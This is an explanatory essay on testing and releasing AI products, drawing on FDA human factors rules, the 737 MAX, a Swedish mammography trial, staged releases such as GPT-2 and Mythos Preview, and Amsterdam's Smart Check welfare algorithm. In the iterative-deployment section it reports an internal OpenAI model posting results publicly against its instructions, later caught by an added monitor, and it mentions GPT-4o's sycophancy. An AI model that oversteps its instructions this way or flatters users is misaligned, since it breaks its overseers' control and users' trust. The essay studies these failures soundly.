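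A maker starts by identifying critical tasks, where a use error could cause serious harm. It then tries to remove the danger through design. If it can't, it adds a safeguard such as an alarm. Warnings and training come last, because people forget their training and lose the manual. For the chatbot, pressing "send" on the message to an adult is a critical task.

The maker then tests the final design with representative users. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group that does different tasks or would probably handle the product differently. It counts children and adults separately. The chatbot company might need 15 younger pupils, 15 older ones, 15 who are still learning English and 15 members of staff who receive the alerts. Tests of this size can reveal problems that many people share, but will usually miss rare ones. The maker's own employees normally can't take part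 because they could bias the results.

Test conditions have to be realistic enough for the results to apply to real use, which may mean dim light, distractions or several alarms at once. Participants may think aloud in earlier tests but not in this one, because people don't narrate what they do at home. If real users would receive training, testers train the participants and then wait before the test, so that some of the training can fade. Pupils testing the chatbot should use their own phones, in the evening, with notifications on.

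A company cannot ethically make a child suicidal to test a button, and a pupil who is acting will find two lines of text easier to read than a pupil who is crying. The FDA faces a milder version of this problem with home dialysis machines, because a test in a conference room may not predict what happens in a patient's bedroom. It accepts that some devices need testing in actual use, after simulated tests have shown they are safe enough to try.

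Observers record errors and close calls, then interview the participants, some of whom will have made several mistakes without noticing. The maker looks for the root cause of each error rather than just reporting a success rate. If 14 of 15 people complete a critical task but the other makes a mistake that could seriously injure someone, the maker has to find out why. Some risk always remains, but the maker must show that reducing it further isn't practicable and that the benefits outweigh it.

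The FDA doesn't accept a promise to correct a harmful flaw in the next version if a design change could correct it now. It also doesn't accept a promise of extra training as the answer to a serious error, unless the maker has evidence that the training works. These rules would be a big change for most software companies, which routinely release products with known faults and fix them later.

Not every maker has to send the FDA such a study. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the agency's May 2026 guidance allows exceptions based on a simple interface, a history of use or existing safeguards. Lenz, who advises device companies, expects that reviewers will often ask for the results anyway.

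### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the chatbot's safety case, the company might claim that pupils aged 13 to 17 can safely use it for homework without supervision, at schools with a trained adult on call. Three smaller claims would support this one. The first is that the chatbot recognises distress, as the thousand messages indicate. The second is that pupils understand its reply, which the human factors test should show once the company has redesigned the button. The third is that alerts reach someone quickly, which the company could check with unannounced drills at a few schools.

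The format makes the argument easier to challenge. A head teacher whose school has nobody on call at night can see that the case doesn't cover that school. A critic can accept all the test results and still object that they don't together establish the main claim. That objection is much harder to make against a list of passed tests.

But the company that writes the safety case also wants to launch the product, so outside review is valuable. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure in which outsiders interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and examine both how the organisation built the system and how well it works. They tried the procedure on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems particular to each. They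 did not test whether a good process causes good outcomes, which they say would take long studies across many fields. The case for importing engineering methods into AI also lacks this evidence, and relies mostly on a plausible account of why they would work and on their long use elsewhere.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing analysed the hazard that later brought down two of its 737 MAX aircraft. The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and under some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when either of two sensors indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

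The engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the movement, counteract it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this assumption. When Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016, pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

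According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not a fault that could cause it. In a real aircraft, a faulty sensor would also trigger the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions.

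On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The alerts came on, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight had met the same fault. They switched off the motor that moved the tail, switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, a similar fault led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

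The NTSB said it was examining the assumptions used to certify the aircraft, not judging the pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure could produce. The FAA and industry had already warned in a joint 2002 study that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

Repeating the same simulator test would not have helped, because every run would have left out the alarms. The FDA's guidance mentions that a realistic test may need multiple alarms. STPA might also have helped, because asking why MCAS would activate wrongly leads to the sensor, and then to the other alerts. This is easier to see in hindsight, though, and Boeing's own process was not careless or informal.

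The chatbot company makes a similar assumption if it expects a distressed pupil to read the reply. The help message may be the only thing on the screen during testing, but at home it may appear among notifications from the group chat that upset her. If the company writes this assumption beside the test that depends on it, a reviewer can at least ask whether anyone has checked it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

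The strongest form of validation measures whether a product improves people's lives. A randomised trial in Sweden did this for an AI system that helps radiologists read mammograms. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, the AI system sorted the mammograms so that some needed only one reader, and it marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome for about 106,000 women.

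Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused trouble, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table includes the detection rate from an earlier analysis of the trial, as summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

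| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI system also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The system therefore passed, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

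*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women had already found no decline in detection and the same rate of false alarms in both groups. This check was important because women were receiving AI-supported screening before the final results were known. Advocates of limited release can also reasonably cite the trial, since no laboratory test could have counted the interval cancers.

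A similar trial of the homework chatbot could compare maths results at schools that had it and schools that didn't, with all pupils tested without its help. Serious self-harm is rare, so a trial would need far more pupils to measure an effect on it. A trial could also take years. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and reported its main outcome in January 2026. In that time, a chatbot company might have replaced its model several times.

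Even the mammography software changed. The trial used version 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares with version 2.1. On past mammograms, the newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial's results strictly apply only to the older version.

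### Products without a fixed specification

The main objection to borrowing these methods for general-purpose AI is that such products are open-ended and can change. A mammography system does one job, which its maker can specify precisely. With the homework chatbot, critics can fairly ask what the company is verifying and how long its findings will remain true.

One reply is to specify a narrow intended use instead of the whole model. A company launching a homework chatbot for teenagers then has to show that it explains school subjects safely and doesn't give advice on medication, but not that the model would give adults sound medication advice. The company can also remove abilities that homework doesn't require, such as playing a romantic partner, which leaves fewer control actions to analyse.

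But pupils won't keep to the intended use. The FDA's revised guidance defines abnormal use as a deliberate act beyond anything the maker could reasonably control through the interface, according to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy. A lonely pupil telling her homework chatbot about her day falls far short of that definition, so the company must plan for her. Strict limits can even create a hazard. If she says she wants to hurt herself, a chatbot restricted to its intended use may reply that it can only discuss schoolwork and fail to show the help message.

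The other approach is to agree on changes in advance. Under the ordinary device rules, a maker must review, test and approve each design change before introducing it. US law also allows a "predetermined change control plan", which suits software that changes often. The maker tells the FDA which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could pose. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process.

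The chatbot company could write a similar plan. After rewording the chatbot's instructions, it would rerun the tests that use the thousand messages about self-harm and the five hundred goodbyes. After switching to a new model, it would rerun every test, and bring back the groups of 15 if the replies to distressed pupils had changed noticeably. Adding a voice feature would fall outside the plan and require a new hazard analysis. The company would also need a contract that let it keep the old model until it had finished testing the new one. It would have no regulator like the FDA to approve the plan, but the schools paying for the chatbot could ask to see the plan and hold the company to it.

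Such plans work best when the maker can predict what kind of change is coming. A mammography company can test an update on thousands of old images from women whose later diagnoses it knows. The chatbot company has no comparable archive of conversations with known outcomes, and a new model might change the chatbot's tone, grasp of slang and willingness to play a character all at once. The company can keep the same written requirements when the model changes, which answers much of the objection, but repeating the old tests will only check for hazards that someone has already listed. The team should therefore also review the control structure before each change of model, and allow enough time to postpone the switch if it finds a new hazard.

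## The case for learning from limited release

A mother who reads little English might ask her son's homework chatbot to translate a letter from the housing office. If the chatbot got the deadline wrong, she could lose her benefits. An interviewer probably wouldn't have asked her about housing letters before release, and she couldn't have mentioned this use because she only thought of it once the chatbot was on her son's phone. A hazard analysis would probably miss it too, since a team can analyse only the uses it has thought of.

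Advocates of limited release point to cases like this. Users vastly outnumber designers and change their habits once they have a product, so some facts about its use don't exist until people have it. After a certain point, more internal preparation means the same colleagues reviewing the same list of hazards. A trial in two schools would put the chatbot in front of several hundred people who have never seen the list, and the company could end the trial in an afternoon. Advocates expect to learn more from a month of the trial than from another six months of meetings.

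### OpenAI's argument since 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, its chief executive, Altman (2023), described more than six months of evaluating and improving the GPT-4 model before release, but said OpenAI still couldn't anticipate every use, abuse or failure. It therefore gave new models to gradually larger groups, and ran the most capable ones as its own services so that it could act against misuse. He also argued that people and institutions need time to adjust. The Spokesman-Review reported that at a Senate hearing a month earlier, he had defended releasing "relatively weak" and "deeply imperfect" technology to help uncover its risks.

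This reasoning works best if each new model is only a small step beyond the last. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to reach human-level ability in a sudden jump, which would have made experience with weak systems a poor guide to dangerous ones. The company now expects continuous progress and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also cautions that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

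Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post inclines the company to release a model unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, raises a more basic objection in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that if superintelligence might cause human extinction, companies should wait until they know how to prevent that. MIRI's objection hardly applies to a homework chatbot, but Brundage's does, because a company that expects to learn from every release will always have a reason for the next one.

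OpenAI's best evidence comes from a limited release to its own employees. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of them a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the existing tests had not revealed. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it also posted them on a public website. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that could interrupt it. When the company recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

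The episode shows that limited use can expose failures that a well-funded testing programme has missed, although better tests might also have exposed them. The existing tests were meant for models that worked for shorter periods, and OpenAI now says that tests should match the length of real tasks. A critic could reasonably argue that a model built to run for days obviously needed tests of that length.

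OpenAI has since attached more conditions to this approach. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level, which meant stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on rewards. OpenAI's latest policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

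Twelve days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading AI companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each agreed level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check. OpenAI still wants to learn from use, but it now accepts much of the case for first showing that its most capable models are safe.

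### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in 1980, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reprinted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). By the time people can see the need, he argued, change has become slow and expensive.

Before launch, the homework chatbot's designers could remove its memory in a day, but they don't know that pupils will confide in it. Two years later they know, but by then teachers have planned their lessons around the chatbot, some schools have closed their homework clubs, and removing the memory would delete records that thousands of pupils rely on.

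Supporters of early work and advocates of limited release both cite Collingridge because each group tries to solve a different half of his problem. Supporters of early work interview people and analyse hazards so that they can learn more while change is still easy. Advocates of limited release start small and avoid commitments that they can't undo, so that they can still make changes easily once they know more.

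Collingridge's own advice favours limited release in some respects. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that he preferred technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He recommended small units, low fixed costs and keeping several options open. He distrusted large, inflexible projects such as nuclear power stations and warned that competition narrows the options people consider.

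But Collingridge gives little support to a company that runs a short trial and then expands as fast as it can. A chatbot that went from two schools to two thousand within a term could become hard to change before anyone understood its effects. He also thought that learning by trial and error required interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". A company that decides alone when to expand its trial doesn't meet that condition, so people who want affected groups to be able to stop a project can also cite him.

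### How a limited release works

The homework chatbot company could begin with selected testers, such as the pupils and staff of two schools that have agreed to take part. They would know that the product was unfinished and whom to call if something went wrong. The company would be tempted to choose friendly schools, and a school that wanted to keep its early access might play down its complaints. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a study of large general-purpose models, proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, which could address both problems.

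The next stage is a trial on a small share of users. The company might turn on the memory at 5% of its schools, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. If pupils with the memory start chatting past midnight in May, exams might be the cause, but exams would affect pupils at the other schools too. The company should assign whole schools rather than individual pupils, because friends share phones.

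Before the trial starts, the company writes down the conditions for stopping it. It might decide to turn off the memory the same day if it shows a pupil's secret to anyone else, or to pause the trial if use after midnight stays a quarter higher than at the comparison schools for two weeks. By the sixth week, the sales team may have promised the memory to two hundred more schools, and everyone will have a reason to explain away a bad number, which is harder to do if the limit was agreed in advance.

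OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions of this kind for dangerous capabilities. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. The leaders have much more discretion in deciding what counts as "sufficiently" than they would in applying a limit on midnight use.

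During the trial, the company monitors whatever the stopping conditions cover and looks for problems nobody listed. It might read a sample of conversations, with permission, and take complaints from anyone at the school. It needs to look at patterns as well as single events. OpenAI found with its long-running model that a sequence of steps could look unacceptable as a whole even when each step looked acceptable. Similarly, most parents would worry if their child messaged the product at 1 a.m. on forty nights, even though one such message is unremarkable.

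Finally, the company needs a way to roll back (return everyone to an earlier version). It must keep the old model and instructions, store the memory in a form the old version can read, and have someone available at weekends who is allowed to make the switch. A company that runs its product on its own servers can roll back quickly, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

A small trial limits harm roughly in proportion to its size. In the earlier example, a memory fault in one of every 10,000 conversations exposed 70 secrets in two weeks after a full launch. A trial with 1,000 conversations a day would expose one or two in the same time. But the trial would also produce evidence more slowly. The first case would take ten days to appear, on average, and the pupil might not report it. A fault that affected one conversation in a million would take almost three years.

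### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news or impersonate others by email. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions over nine months. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed.

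Between releases, the team looked for misuse on public forums and worked with four universities and institutes. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by the model, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The team saw some discussion of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no clear attempts at it. That reassured OpenAI enough to publish the largest version. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the monitoring could easily have missed governments and skilled criminals, who don't plan their work on public forums.

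Altman has since called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. Brundage, who worked on the release, maintains that the caution was responsible given what OpenAI knew, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*. The model did little visible harm, but the caution was still reasonable because finding that out delayed the full release by only nine months.

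Anthropic, another AI company, restricted a far more capable model in April 2026. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. An attacker with the same model could have found such flaws too, so Anthropic limited access to organisations that defend widely used software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

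OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size, while Anthropic staged Mythos Preview by user. Anyone could download each version of GPT-2 as it came out, so OpenAI could postpone the next version but couldn't take back those it had released. Students at Brown University also published a similar model before OpenAI had finished. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview on servers where it could cut off access, and the first users' job was to repair flaws before attackers found them. The delay could therefore protect millions of people who would never use the model, whereas the GPT-2 delay mainly gave researchers and the public time to prepare.

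Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before using them on models as capable as Mythos. This is a sensible way to learn from use when mistakes with the stronger model could be disastrous. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

Anthropic chose the first users itself, so a small software project it overlooked would have had less time to prepare. Governments have also started to influence such choices. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

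### Objections and replies

Critics object that limited release turns users into test subjects without their consent. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that ChatGPT users could stop OpenAI from using their conversations to improve its models. That gave them control over their data, but not over whether they helped find a new model's faults. Advocates can reply that a full launch exposes even more people without asking them, and that selected testers can give proper consent. This is a good answer for the two volunteer schools, but it doesn't cover the random 5% unless the company also asks those pupils and their parents and lets them refuse without losing the rest of the chatbot.

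Some harms also cannot be reversed. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and after that nobody could roll it back. Even OpenAI's internal trial had a permanent effect, though a harmless one. The company quickly withdrew the results its model had posted, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work. If the model had posted someone's medical records, withdrawing them would have been just as ineffective.

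Advocates accept that limited release suits reversible harms best. For more dangerous models, OpenAI says it may restrict access to trusted users, or release something the AI has made instead of the AI itself. The chatbot company could likewise test most features with pupils but check the replies about self-harm much more thoroughly beforehand. This weakens the advocates' case considerably, because the company must identify the irreversible harms before the trial starts, which takes the early analysis that limited release was supposed to make less important.

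People who don't use a product rarely appear in its metrics. A dashboard can show conversations, ratings and late-night use, but it leaves out the classmate whose family troubles a pupil typed into the chatbot. The company can partly fix this by surveying everyone at the trial schools, including pupils who refuse to use the chatbot, and by asking teachers what has changed. But it has to recognise that people like the classmate are affected before it can think of asking them, so a good trial also needs a stakeholder map.

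Slow harms are harder to detect. A one-term trial in two schools might reveal that pupils chat too late at night, but not that they write worse essays two years later. Short-term measures can even mislead. OpenAI admitted that the GPT-4o update had relied too much on immediate feedback from users (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The chatbot's maker could withhold the memory feature from a group of schools for two years, then compare their pupils' unaided writing with that of pupils who had it. Few companies would willingly wait that long, and the chatbot would have changed several times by the end. Still, internal testing is no better at finding harms that take years to develop, so this objection is a stronger argument against fast expansion than against limited release.

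### Who pays for the learning

The two camps agree on a lot in practice. OpenAI describes testing before release as essential, and companies in the high-stakes fields that advocates of early testing admire, such as medical devices, also monitor their products after release. Few people on either side would defend launching the homework chatbot everywhere without testing it first, or claim that a company could stop monitoring it after a successful launch.

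They still disagree about who should bear the burden of finding faults. Interviews and internal tests cost the company wages and delay its launch, while a limited release puts some of the burden on pupils, such as the one whose secret got out. Advocates of limited release stress that waiting also hurts pupils, since one who can't afford a tutor gets no help with fractions while the company runs more tests. Their critics reply that the pupils who take the early risk are often not the ones who benefit, because the improved version goes to everybody else.

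The company could partly offset the risk of the trial by paying for a counsellor to be on call at the trial schools and compensating anyone the chatbot harms. It could also choose schools that already support their pupils well, because the schools most likely to volunteer for a free trial may be those that can't afford a counsellor.

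## Whether affected people should be able to stop a project

Suppose the company behind the homework chatbot asks a panel of parents and pupils whether the memory should be on by default. The panel answers that it doesn't want the memory at all, and several parents add that they don't want the chatbot either. The company turns the memory off by default and launches on the first day of term as planned. It has consulted the people affected and changed the product in response, but the panel had no power to stop the project.

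Critics of this arrangement argue that consulting people does not give them a say. Developers use interviews, hazard analysis and trials in two schools to work out how to make a product safe, on the assumption that it will be built. The critics want to decide first whether anyone should build it, and they want the people who would live with the consequences to share in that decision.

### Arnstein's ladder

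*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), from city planning, is the best-known account of the difference between giving advice and having power. It sorts the ways officials involve citizens into eight rungs by how much power the citizens get. The table applies these rungs to the chatbot, starting from the bottom.

| Arnstein's group | Rung | What the chatbot company might do |
|---|---|---|
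| Nonparticipation | Manipulation | Put three parents on a board so that it can print their names in a brochure |
| Nonparticipation | Therapy | Hold evening sessions to help worried parents feel calmer about AI |
| Tokenism | Informing | Write to parents with the launch date |
| Tokenism | Consultation | Survey pupils and read the answers |
| Tokenism | Placation | Ask a panel for formal advice, then decide alone whether to follow it |
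| Citizen power | Partnership | Negotiate the rules for the memory with the panel |
| Citizen power | Delegated power | Give parents and pupils most of the seats on the committee that approves the launch |
| Citizen power | Citizen control | Hand the running of the chatbot to the families who use it |

On the rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation that she calls tokenism, people can speak and may be heard, but they have no "muscle" to make anyone act on what they say. Most methods designers use to learn from stakeholders, even value dams, amount only to consultation or placation, which are both on those rungs.

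Arnstein thought that participation without power mostly helps the people in charge, because they can "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. She acknowledged that her ladder of participation was a simplification. It ranks arrangements only by who decides, so a high rank doesn't guarantee a safer product.

### Participation in AI

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) made a similar complaint about AI, warning against "participation-washing", in which a company uses the language of participation to cover an unequal relationship. They pointed out that much of the participation in AI is work people do without knowing it. Photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, a huge collection used to train image-recognition systems, contributed to every product built on it, often without being asked.

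Consultation is usually brief, perhaps a workshop or two, after which the experts return to their offices. Sloane and colleagues write that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the workshops can become performances in which the experts ignore what people tell them. The same could happen at AI companies if a regulator required them to hold stakeholder interviews.

Sloane and colleagues prefer long partnerships in which designers and communities work as equals, but they doubt that companies can sustain them. A software product makes money by spreading to new places at little extra cost, whereas a partnership has to start again in each place. The chatbot company could work closely with two schools for a year, and pupils at the next two thousand schools would still get a product built around other people's answers. This is a strong objection to early interviews and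 limited release too, since both rely on a few people to speak for many. Sloane and colleagues propose consent, pay, a way to opt out and a budget for continued participation, but not a general veto.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces how participation has served very different interests. In Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers used it to give workers more control over new technology. Large American companies adopted similar methods to make better office products at lower cost, but gave users little power. Decades earlier, British colonial governments in Africa had ruled through local chiefs so that foreign rule looked like self-government. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so this criticism came partly from within the industry.

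### Objections to a veto

Birhane and colleagues also give some of the best arguments against letting a panel make the final decision. Every invitation leaves some people out, and they are typically the worst off: people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people. A parents' panel for the homework chatbot would probably attract confident parents with free evenings. The company can correct for that bias by talking to others if the panel only advises, but if the panel has a veto, parents who already pay for tutors could block a chatbot that would mostly help pupils who have none.

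Another objection is that a panel convened by a private company lacks legitimacy. Birhane and colleagues argue that such a panel can't stand in for elected institutions and laws, which should settle matters of serious public concern. Their argument limits the company's authority over these matters as well as the panel's.

A veto can also leave people worse off than the project would have. The alternative to a new system is usually whatever happens now, but people tend to judge the system against an ideal. If the panel blocks the chatbot because it might misread a pupil's message about self-harm at one in the morning, the pupil may have nobody to tell at that hour.

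Supporters of a veto can answer that a company's board doesn't represent pupils either, and that a refusal is easier to undo than many harms, since the company can come back in six months with a better proposal. The second argument works well for a new product that nobody depends on yet, but less well when people are already suffering under the existing system, as they were in Amsterdam.

### Smart Check

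When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that the Pulitzer Center republished.

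Officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

Amsterdam's team therefore chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and also details such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background.

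The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that such data can reflect past prejudice. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

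The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Officials assessed its effects on privacy and human rights and listed it in a public register. Çapkurt (2025), in the Dutch legal article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, adds that the application form told people about the algorithm and that they could refuse to let it process their data, but nobody did.

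### The Participation Council's advice

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented recipients. The team presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and answered questions. Two more meetings followed.

In response to the council's advice, the team reduced the number of variables in the model and removed some that could discriminate, including age. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council identified specific variables that worried citizens, and the team also took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly.

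But the council mainly advised the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data this way. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The council then stopped taking part in the project, and the city continued it.

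This is almost exactly what Arnstein meant by placation. The council influenced what went into the model but had no power to stop it from being built. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but council member Anke van der Vliet remembers asking a practical question, which was whether Smart Check would help her or hurt her.

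The city didn't give elected politicians much more of a say. City council members heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. People who think elected bodies should make such decisions, rather than advisory panels, would therefore also have had reason to object.

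### Reweighting and the live pilot

In May 2022 the team tried the first model on recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones to see which flags were mistaken, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

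The team also took the unusual step of checking its caseworkers for bias. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse for applications that hadn't needed investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between traces of a migration background and errors. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

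Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, still objected. He argued that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Lighthouse Reports later found a side effect of this sort. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely to be flagged than other blameless applicants, and the reweighting widened the gap.

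The city then used the model on real applications. Çapkurt reports that it scored 1,582 and flagged 408. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The journalists found that the model sent more people for investigation than the old process, and was barely better, if at all, at choosing those who needed it. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low because so many of the training cases had needed investigation. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

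On Openresearch.amsterdam, the city gives a more favourable account of the pilot. It says the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the result on bias was inconclusive.

Even the two accounts from the joint investigation disagree about how the pilot worked. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model "fully replaced" the caseworkers' screening. The sources also give different dates: the Pulitzer Center's article gives a planned start of March 2023, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, the city's research site gives April to August, and the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives April to July.

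Both the register and Çapkurt describe employees checking applications after the model had flagged them. That fits Lighthouse's version better, since checking 408 flagged applications differs from independently screening all 1,582. If Lighthouse is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants. Any claim that the model did better or worse than the caseworkers would then be rather uncertain.

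The pilot was also small. If half of its 408 flags were mistaken, and men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model with no sex bias would produce a gap at least that wide by chance about one time in six.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the project. The city council agreed the following April. (Lighthouse's summary, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, puts the end in autumn 2024, later than the other accounts.) The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

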